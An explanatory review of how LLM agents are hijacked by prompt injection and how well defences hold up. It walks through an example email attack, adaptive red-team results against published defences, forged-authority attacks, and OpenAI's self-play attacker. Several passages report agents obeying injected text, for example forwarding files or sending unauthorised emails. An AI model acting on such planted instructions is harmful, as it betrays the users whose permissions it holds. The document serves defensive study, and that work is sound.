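# Why the security of LLM agents lags their deployment: the attacker advantage and the state of defensive guidance

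## How LLM agents are hijacked, and what an attacker advantage would mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. It works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action until it finishes the task. Agents now write software, handle correspondence and browse the web for their users. To do this, they must read text written by strangers, and they act with their users' permissions. An attacker who controls some of that text may therefore be able to control the agent.

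Many researchers and several security agencies think that attackers currently have the advantage. Others think that better training is gradually reducing it, that designing the surrounding software well can remove it, or that it exists mostly because people haven't taken precautions. These positions overlap, and part of the disagreement is about terminology, because people use "attacker advantage" to mean at least three different things. Distinguishing these meanings requires some understanding of how an attack works.

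### What an agent consists of

CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, became CAISSI later that year.) The scaffolding is more commonly called the harness. It is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and enforces any limits. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, such as "send this file to this address", the harness carries it out.

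Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent more fully as a system that takes in input from its environment, keeps state across turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A stateless chatbot turns one input into one output, so a filter on each can check everything it receives and produces. A chatbot's bad answer also stays on the screen until a person acts on it, whereas an agent's bad output may itself be an action.

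Before each step, the harness combines the developer's standing rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and any tool results into one input for the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe this input as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Special markers divide the stream into ranked roles such as system, user and tool output. The developer's rules take priority over the user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. But the model's tendency to follow this ranking comes from training, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that developers typically cannot prove that a model will keep instructions and data apart.

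### A hijacking, step by step

Suppose an accountant, Maria, has an agent that can read her mail, open files on the company drive and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's email.

1. The harness places her request after the developer's rules and passes both to the model. The model responds with a call to the mail tool: fetch today's unread messages.
2. The harness runs the call and appends the result, eleven emails, to the same stream. Ten are ordinary. The eleventh comes from a stranger, and below a dull question about an invoice it has a paragraph telling any assistant that reads the mailbox to forward the payroll file to an outside address.
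3. The model must now continue a text that contains two requests, Maria's and the stranger's. If its training holds, it treats the paragraph as something to summarise, and perhaps warns her. If not, its next output is a call to open the payroll file.
4. The harness checks whether Maria's account may open that file. It may, and the contents join the stream.
5. The model produces a call to send the file to the stranger's address. The harness checks whether Maria's account may send mail. It may.
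6. The model goes back to the summary, and Maria reads a tidy account of her morning's mail.

The stranger could only send Maria an email, which anyone can do. Nobody stole a password, and every permission check returned the correct result.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone has tricked it into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the company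 lost its billing information. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for which task.

The compiler's code kept the customer's file name separate from its own, but mixed up their permissions. Hardy's remedy was to make each reference to a file carry its own permission, so that a customer could name only files they had the right to use. Maria's agent has a worse form of the problem because it mixes up the orders themselves. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that an LLM is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that designers can reduce the risk but should not expect to eliminate it. Much of the later argument is about whether this conclusion applies to the whole system or only to the model inside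 it.

### Kinds of attack and defence

The term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, means placing instructions where a model will process them, so that it departs from what its developer or user asked. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) divides prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, for instance a customer who talks a support chatbot into revealing internal data. In indirect injection, the attacker supplies outside content that the agent reads on someone else's behalf, as the stranger did with Maria's mailbox. CAISI also calls this agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a related attack in which a user tries to get a model past its own safety training. Jailbreaks and injections share some techniques, but in a hijacking the user is the victim.

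*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first account of indirect injection. The team built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could search, fetch web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to look through the address book and send the same malicious message onward, which made the email a worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack to its memory, and the attack resumed in a new session when the user asked about the last conversation. The team also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product, by hiding text in a web page that the user had open. The chatbot then persuaded a tester playing a journalist to reveal a name, and offered a link with the name encoded in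 it. Attacks on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot were less successful, losing much of their effect inside larger programs. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

Measurements of how vulnerable agents are to hijacking depend heavily on whether the attacker can revise the attack. A static attack is a text written in advance and left unchanged, while an adaptive attack is revised repeatedly to beat a particular defence. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), early benchmarks put a fixed attack text into a tool's output, and by mid-2025 such texts no longer worked on the leading models. In the autumn of 2025, several groups showed that adaptive attacks still succeeded.

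An early and clear case is CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025. CAISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. The strongest attack already in the set succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the model, using some of the tasks for practice and keeping others back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks kept back, and the new attacks also worked in the three simulated settings they weren't designed for. The model is long out of date, but with any model, a low success rate for old attacks may only show that the attacks are old.

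Adapting an attack no longer requires people. Kurakin and colleagues use sixteen agents in eight teams to do it. Each agent submits a candidate text, receives a score for how close the target model came to making the tool call the attacker wants, and tries again. The agents share notes on a whiteboard and copy from a leaderboard of the best candidates so far.

Defences fall into three families. Model hardening trains the model to ignore instructions that arrive in outside content. Input filters scan that content for likely attacks and block or remove them. System-level defences set limits in the harness, so that even a hijacked model cannot, for example, send a payroll file outside the company.

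### Three meanings of "attacker advantage"

As a working definition, attackers have the advantage if they can succeed with less effort than defenders need to stop them, or if they succeed more reliably than defenders stop them when both sides make a similar effort. This definition covers three separate questions, and writers often treat evidence about one as if it answered another.

Laboratory tests can show who wins when attackers and defenders both adapt, but only under the conditions of the test. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the attackers revised their texts hundreds of times while the target model stayed fixed, and the Gemini models ran without the filters and other outside protections that Google normally adds. The attacker's goal was also deliberately harmless. In one scenario, the user is booking a tutoring session, and the attack succeeds if the agent logs a health reading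 instead. This choice is sensible because a model may refuse to leak a password only because it recognises that as bad, even though it would obey a stranger on anything else. But it means the test measures whether a model without outside protections obeys outsiders, not whether a complete product would lose a payroll file.

The attacker's advantage also depends on whose costs are lower. Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that injection requires less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. An attacker who succeeds once in a thousand emails may still make a profit, because emails cost almost nothing to send, while one who succeeds half the time may not if each success takes an expert a month. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a paper about jailbreaks, notes that the standard success rate misses this difference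 in effort, because it counts an attack the same whether it worked on the first query or used up the entire budget. The paper's proposed replacement gives slower successes lower scores, but with the settings in the paper, even the slowest success gets at least 0.8 of a point. No formula of this kind includes what the defender spends on training and monitoring, or loses when a cautious agent declines useful tasks. Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. David C observes that an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, and that an alert defender could detect the failed tool calls along the way.

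How often attackers profit in practice, and at whose expense, depends on how many criminals try, what access companies have given their agents, and whether some older fraud pays better. A test score therefore does not automatically carry over to real attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a clinical trial. A success rate describes the attacks and targets in the study, and a claim about safety needs a further argument that these represent the attacks and targets one cares about.

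SQL injection shows that attackers can succeed for years even when a complete defence exists. In these attacks, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this completely, because the database can never interpret the input as a command. Yet according to David C, such attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 because few websites had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare.

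All three meanings differ from the deployment gap, which is the time between a product's spread and the arrival of usable guidance for it. Greshake and colleagues complained in early 2023 that companies were rushing to build LLMs into their products without adequate guardrails or safety evaluations. In January 2026 CAISI was still asking industry which controls could secure an agent, how mature those controls were, and whether agents were already in wide use on the open internet. This long delay may well have helped attackers, but it does not show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. A product can go without guidance for years and suffer little harm because no criminal is interested in it, and guidance available at launch helps little if no available defence works.

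### Why a success rate needs its attempt budget

Most of the evidence on these questions comes as percentages, and a percentage can change enormously with the number of tries behind it. Let p be the chance that a single attempt works, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^k.

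With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 392 attempts, a number that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a real experiment, it is 98%. An agent that resists 99% of attempts is therefore not safe from an attacker who can keep trying, as the stranger emailing Maria can.

Real attempts are not independent and do not share one fixed p, so the formula can err in either direction. Because scenarios differ in difficulty, it overstates the risk to the defender. Suppose an attacker makes 100 tries at each of 100 scenarios, with an average p of 1%. If every scenario has a 1% chance per try, the attacker succeeds in about 63 of them. If ten have a 10% chance and the other ninety have none, the average is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds in only ten. CAISI's results look much more like the second case. Across five malicious tasks, the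 average success rate was 57% after one try and 80% after 25. If every try at every task had an independent 57% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at all five within 25 tries.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general pattern using data from an earlier experiment with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the success rate grew with repeated attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose far more slowly, roughly as −log(success) ≈ a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The difference comes from a small group of requests with a tiny p, which keep failing long after the rest have succeeded. One small model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the slower curve because every request eventually succeeded.

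An attacker gains less from resending the same prompt than from trying new ones. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports tests on a very small model that obeyed an injected instruction about half the time. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed in more than 99% of cases, but resending one unchanged prompt ten times succeeded in about 94%.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so p rises as the attack goes on. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), who give the formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that it does not necessarily describe such attacks. Kurakin and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. In their strongest test, which used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the target had withstood every attack in 87 of 100 scenarios after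 150 queries and in 66 after the full budget of 320. If p had stayed at the rate implied by the first 150 queries, about 74 scenarios would have survived all 320, so the attackers seem to have improved as they went. The evidence is thin, though, and for the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash the same calculation correctly predicts that 10 scenarios would survive the full budget, which gives no sign of improvement.

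Both "87% resistant" and "66% resistant" are therefore true of the same model facing the same attacker. Kurakin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by including the number of attempts in the name of their measure. The attack resistance rate after k attempts, ARR@k, is the share of scenarios in which none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeds, so the 87% is an ARR@150. The name of the more common measure, attack success rate, doesn't include the number of attempts, and the rate may be a share of scenarios or of individual attempts.

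Omitting the number of attempts has misled researchers before. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a jailbreak study in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, and found that the higher-scoring method had been given 392 attempts at each request while the other had one. Nguyen and colleagues showed that limiting attempts can reverse a ranking. Against one open model, a rewriting attack beat a story-telling attack by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%, although the change also cut its separate lines of search from five to one. They recommend publishing success as a curve against the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest an easier precaution, checking how well simple repetition works. They sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a model with a reputation for caution, 50 times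 each with the randomness of its output increased. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, which is higher than an earlier study had reported for most of the purpose-built jailbreaks it tried on that model.

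## The case that attackers hold a lasting advantage

People who expect attackers to stay ahead base their case mainly on how language models work, and secondarily on attack success rates. They argue that a model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read, so defenders can block known attacks but not the whole class. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains the problem by comparing it with SQL injection, which looks similar but which web developers eventually brought under control.

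### Why databases could be fixed

Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. A carelessly written site pastes whatever the customer types into a database command such as "find all orders where the surname is '...'". If a customer types a closing quotation mark followed by a second command, the quotation mark ends the surname and the database runs the second command. Stripping out suspicious characters helps only until someone finds a way to write them that the developer didn't think of.

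With a parameterised query, the site first sends the command with a blank where the surname will go, and the database works out the command's structure before the site supplies the surname. The command is then already fixed, so the database compares the customer's text with its stored surnames, whatever the text contains. David C explains in his NCSC post that in SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, while data is something it stores or uses in a query. Because the engine handles them differently, a developer can enforce the difference.

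David C argues that an LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data for a developer to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The developer can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, or scan for hidden commands. David C sees all three as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that doesn't have it. The developer also can't keep the CV separate by using a placeholder, because the model has to read the CV to score it, and anything the model reads can affect what it writes next.

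He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether an LLM suits the job. He also fears a repeat of the SQL injection breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

Ye and colleagues looked for the missing boundary inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role (system, user, tool output and so on) and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, this "role probe" could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. On average, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability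 of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words. The model was recognising its own reasoning by its style, which an attacker can copy.

The same team then asked agents to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. When the command was only made to look like the user's, it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the page also contained fake reasoning written in the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In a related test, rewording the fake reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The results show that training hadn't given these models, all from 2025, a firm boundary, but they don't rule out that training could.

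Two papers attempt the stronger claim. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Its proof treats all possible prompts as points on a map with a safe region and an unsafe one. If a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and treats nearly identical prompts in nearly identical ways, at least one prompt exactly on the border also gets through unchanged, because safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to it. The proof requires a map without gaps and doesn't cover systems that can refuse a prompt. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared representation, provided that nothing enforces a separation between them. Neither result rules out an imperfect defence that stops nearly every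 attack.

### OpenAI, Schneier and Willison

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Atlas, a browser it had already released, which includes an agent that can click and type in the user's logged-in accounts. Two weeks after David C's post, the company wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an LLM to write injections, which it could test on a simulation of the agent and revise before using them. One of these injections was an email placed in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

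This admission carries some weight because OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to say the opposite. But OpenAI also expects to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before criminals do, and points out that its own attacking model can read the agent's hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't. People can also tolerate a risk that is never fully solved, as most do when they use email despite scams.

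Security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan are more pessimistic. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), they argue that each obvious fix gives attackers something new to exploit. Attackers can insert the delimiters that developers use to mark off outside text, claim a higher rank when developers rank the sources of instructions, and attack a second model added as a check. Developers can keep outsiders from using the real role markers, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest that attackers may only need to sound like a trusted source.

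Schneier and Raghavan propose a trilemma in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast, smart agent has no time to verify what it reads. A smart, secure one is slow because it checks everything, and a fast, secure one has deliberately limited abilities. They return to this in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from January 2026, where they imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A human worker knows what normally happens at that window and asks the boss if in doubt, but they say an LLM decides without asking.

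The essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but it leaves open whether anyone could build an immune LLM that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel. Its argument therefore supports only "unsolved". The trilemma also allows for secure agents, such as a drive-through system that understands only food orders and passes everything else to a manager. The pessimism applies mostly to general-purpose assistants like Maria's, which people want because they can handle anything in the inbox.

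The software developer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, puts more emphasis on the attacker's persistence. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on his weblog, argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade". A 1% failure rate might be tolerable if failures were accidents, but an attacker searches for the inputs that cause them and can reuse them once found. He has the same worry about stacking imperfect protections, because somebody will still get through if attacks are only made harder. Willison (2026) later accepted that the labs' training seems to make injection much harder, but he still advises against putting an agent into production where an injection could cause irreversible damage. When limited to irreversible damage, the argument is hard to fault, but it also implies that stopping 99% of attacks might be good enough for an agent whose mistakes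 are easy to undo.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

If defenders can only block what they have already seen, new defences should look strong when they appear and fail once attackers study them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put twelve published defences through this test. The team of fourteen included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences worked in four ways:

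- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, and RPO adds wording optimised to resist jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, like RPO, is mainly for jailbreaks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that flag suspicious text.
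- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a harmless request to summarise. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they probably came from the outside text.

The attacks also came in four kinds, all of which involved repeatedly proposing texts, scoring them and revising the best. Gradient attacks use access to the model's internals to calculate which wording changes would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking LLM on the scores its attempts receive. Search attacks have an LLM mutate a pool of earlier attempts. The fourth kind came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Against each defence, the researchers ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work.

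Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The table compares the seven defences that the team could add to different models on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. The search attack had up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

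| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
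| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show that a static test can mislead. The static attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so a useless defence would have scored perfectly. PIGuard was the most effective defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it still failed in 71% of scenarios and nearly halved the agent's usefulness. Defences outside the table did no better. The search attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96% of scenarios, although the defence's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time.

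MELON's failure shows why attackers benefit from moving second. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the researchers gave it a description of the defence, the search soon produced text that told any system merely summarising it to disregard the instructions. MELON's second run then showed no sign of the attack, and the success rate rose to 95%.

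The human attackers did better still. On the 29 scenarios where the team could compare the two methods, at least one participant beat each scenario, while the search attack beat 69%. This is partly because many people tried each scenario. The most successful person to attempt all 29 beat 75% of them. Most submissions failed, and across three of the defences, between 0.2% and 1.3% of those aimed at GPT-5 Mini worked. A defence can therefore block more than 98% of attempts and still be beaten when many people attack it, much as the formula for repeated attempts would suggest.

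These results are strong evidence that the defences of 2025 didn't work against determined attackers. They are weaker evidence for a lasting advantage. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters fed back the filter's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and not what breaking it would cost. The cost already varied by model. With no added defence, the median successful search took 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. The researchers believed that a bigger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't demonstrate it, and newer models have since become more resistant. They also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside content, because most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail against them. (They add that such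 designs suit a limited set of tasks.)

A published defence also differs from a deployed product, because the defence stays fixed while attackers work on it and a product's owner can respond. The history of Nasr and colleagues' own field gives some reason for pessimism here, since researchers spent a decade breaking one defence after another for image classifiers. They note one exception, training that generates new, optimised attacks as it proceeds, which produced meaningful robustness to the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI's work on Atlas broadly follows that approach.

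### When the attacker lies instead of giving orders

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even if training taught models to ignore every order from a stranger, attackers could still get their way by making false claims. In the paper's example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email needn't contain a disguised command. The right response depends on whether the claim is true, and an agent that disregards all such claims will also disregard the honest ones.

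To describe these cases they borrow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may properly pass to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although the information is the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosing information to taking actions in general. Five parameters describe each norm, and a request that Maria's agent send the payroll file to an auditor would have all of them:

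- The sender is whoever made the request, perhaps Maria, perhaps someone posing as her.
- The receiver is whoever gets the result, here the supposed auditor.
- The subject is whoever the information concerns, in this case Maria's colleagues.
- The information type is what the request would release or do, here the release of salary records.
- The transmission principle is the condition that makes the flow acceptable, such as Maria's approval.

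An attack gives a false value for at least one parameter of the context. A fake system message misstates the sender, while "ignore previous instructions" claims authority the attacker doesn't have. On this account, old-fashioned injections are crude lies about context, and attackers will need more plausible ones as models improve.

In their first experiment, the researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one pair, about a contract, the first email said that company policy had already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second said only that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers then tested whether two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could pick out the emails with false claims of authority. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a filter rates a randomly chosen email with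 a false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen email without one. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the filters saw only the emails. Whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user has authorised, and no filter can tell that from the email alone. The agents did see the user's request, yet they often sent replies when the user had asked only for a summary. In those cases, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails with a false claim and 50% of those without one, so the false claim made little difference. Meta SecAlign, the version of this model trained to resist injection, replied to 88% and 85% respectively.

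The second experiment let the attacker adapt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the attacker and the email agent, in 150 scenarios where the user hadn't authorised any reply. The attacker could try up to 45 emails per scenario, in three separate sequences of fifteen. The original emails had succeeded in only one of the 150 scenarios (0.67%), but the revised ones succeeded in 96.7%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission, and quote it further down the email thread. In one case the agent had identified the original email as an injection, but then accepted the forged quotation as the user's own words. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, at rates from 63% on GPT-5.4 to 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

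The set-up made this striking failure easier to produce. The agent's standing instructions told it to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. Any email it sent counted as a successful attack, even a routine acknowledgement that would do little harm. The agent also could not check the user's sent mail, where it could have seen that the forged message was missing.

### The impossibility argument

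Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's title rests on a more general argument, which they state informally and then prove in a simple form. It runs as follows:

1. An agent must decide whether to act from what it can observe. Some of this it can verify, and the rest consists of claims it can't check.
2. For some action, there is an honest situation in which the action is appropriate, and an attacker can fake a situation that looks exactly the same but in which the action is wrong.
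3. Since the two situations look identical, the agent acts with the same probability, p, in both.
4. Its chance of wrongly acting in the fake situation is p, and its chance of wrongly refusing in the honest one is 1 − p.

If an agent can't tell attacks from honest requests, the share of attacks it lets through and the share of honest requests it blocks add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A stricter policy blocks more attacks but also more honest requests. Being able to judge people's interests doesn't help either. If an email says that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave, replying serves the user if the claim is true and the attacker if it is invented.

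The logic is sound, but almost everything depends on the premise that the attacker can produce a perfect imitation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish that such pairs exist in every deployment. Where they do exist, the theorem gives no indication of how common they are or how much the errors cost. Suppose that a share q of the emails that look a certain way are forgeries, that acting on a forgery costs L, and that refusing an honest request costs B. The expected cost per email is then

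q·p·L + (1 − q)(1 − p)·B.

If q is the probability that an email is forged, L the loss from acting on a forgery and B the loss from refusing an honest request, the agent can keep its expected loss per email to the smaller of qL and (1 − q)B by always acting or always refusing. For example, if one email in a thousand is forged, acting on a forgery costs £5,000 and refusing an honest request wastes £1 of somebody's time, then always refusing costs about £1 per email, compared with £5 for always acting. Those refusals still include unavoidable errors in the theorem's sense, but a company could easily tolerate them at low volume. With a million honest requests a day, they would cost £1 million a day, which the company might not accept.

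The argument applies equally to people. A human accountant who can't check a forged approval faces the same choice, and companies have long dealt with this by requiring a phone call or a second signature. So the argument can't show that LLMs are especially vulnerable. That would take evidence of how often they err when they have the information to decide correctly, and models differ widely in this. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email combined a request the user had authorised with an unauthorised one to contact an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

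The theorem doesn't apply if the agent can verify with a trusted source whether Maria really approved the transfer, because the honest and fake situations then no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree, and suggest cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, checks against external records, or asking the user. But they argue that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while each check covers only some of them. However, a defender needs to verify only the claims in an inbox that would justify doing something harmful, and can have the agent refuse when no check is available. This makes the agent less autonomous, which is the trade-off they predict.

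Asking the user is probably the weakest of these checks. Willison describes a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that regularly asked for permission. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Automatic checks avoid user fatigue, but they need something to check against. An agent that pays invoices can match each one to a purchase order, but an agent answering a stranger's first email may have no record to consult.

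## The case that better-trained models are removing the advantage

Nasr and colleagues noted that one defence for image classifiers, training that generates new attacks as it proceeds, had held up fairly well. The optimistic view of agent security is that the same approach now works for language models. Before release, a developer can attack its own model as often as it likes, using information that outsiders lack and without anyone watching for failed attempts. It can then train the model to resist whatever worked, which protects everyone who uses that model. If developers can do this faster than outsiders find new weaknesses, those that remain should become rare and hard to find.

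Better-trained models could remove the attacker's advantage by making attacks harder, even if attackers always have some way in. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this on behalf of OpenAI. Yet Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and they expect a cycle in which each more robust model helps to train a stronger attacker, which in turn helps to train the next model. Google's security team likewise treats indirect injection as an ongoing problem rather than one that is solved once (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

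Earlier safety training took its attacks from human red-teamers, LLMs prompted to write them, or incidents in live products. Wallace and colleagues argue that these collections are too small, so a model quickly learns their patterns but stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt. People also can't write attacks fast enough to supply a large training run.

### Training an attacker against a defender

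GPT-Red is an LLM that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning of a production model. The method was self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. If Maria's inbox were one of the training tasks, a round would go like this:

1. The training software chooses a task (summarise the inbox), a place where an outsider could write (the body of one email) and a goal for the attacker (send the payroll file to an outside address).
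2. GPT-Red sees Maria's latest request and the original email. It writes an attack, tries it on the defending model and revises it. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and often how probable each word of the defender's output was.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
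4. The software puts the attack in the email and lets the defender continue with the task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes Maria's summary.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models, and another round begins.

The defender must finish the task because it could otherwise resist every injection by doing nothing. An agent that refused to open Maria's inbox would never leak the payroll file. It would deny GPT-Red a reward, but it wouldn't earn one itself. OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), that it also tested general ability and the refusal of legitimate requests, and found normal capabilities unaffected. That is an improvement on PIGuard and the other filters that made agents much less useful.

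The checks on GPT-Red's attacks matter for a similar reason. An attacking model can succeed by rewriting parts of the exchange that no outsider controls, such as the format of a search tool's results, but a defender would learn little from such attacks.

Wallace and colleagues also had to stop the attacker from repeating itself. When they trained it against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow style of attack. Training it against many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to search for each one's particular weakness. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tested the attacks that succeeded against one model on the other eight, where they didn't always work.

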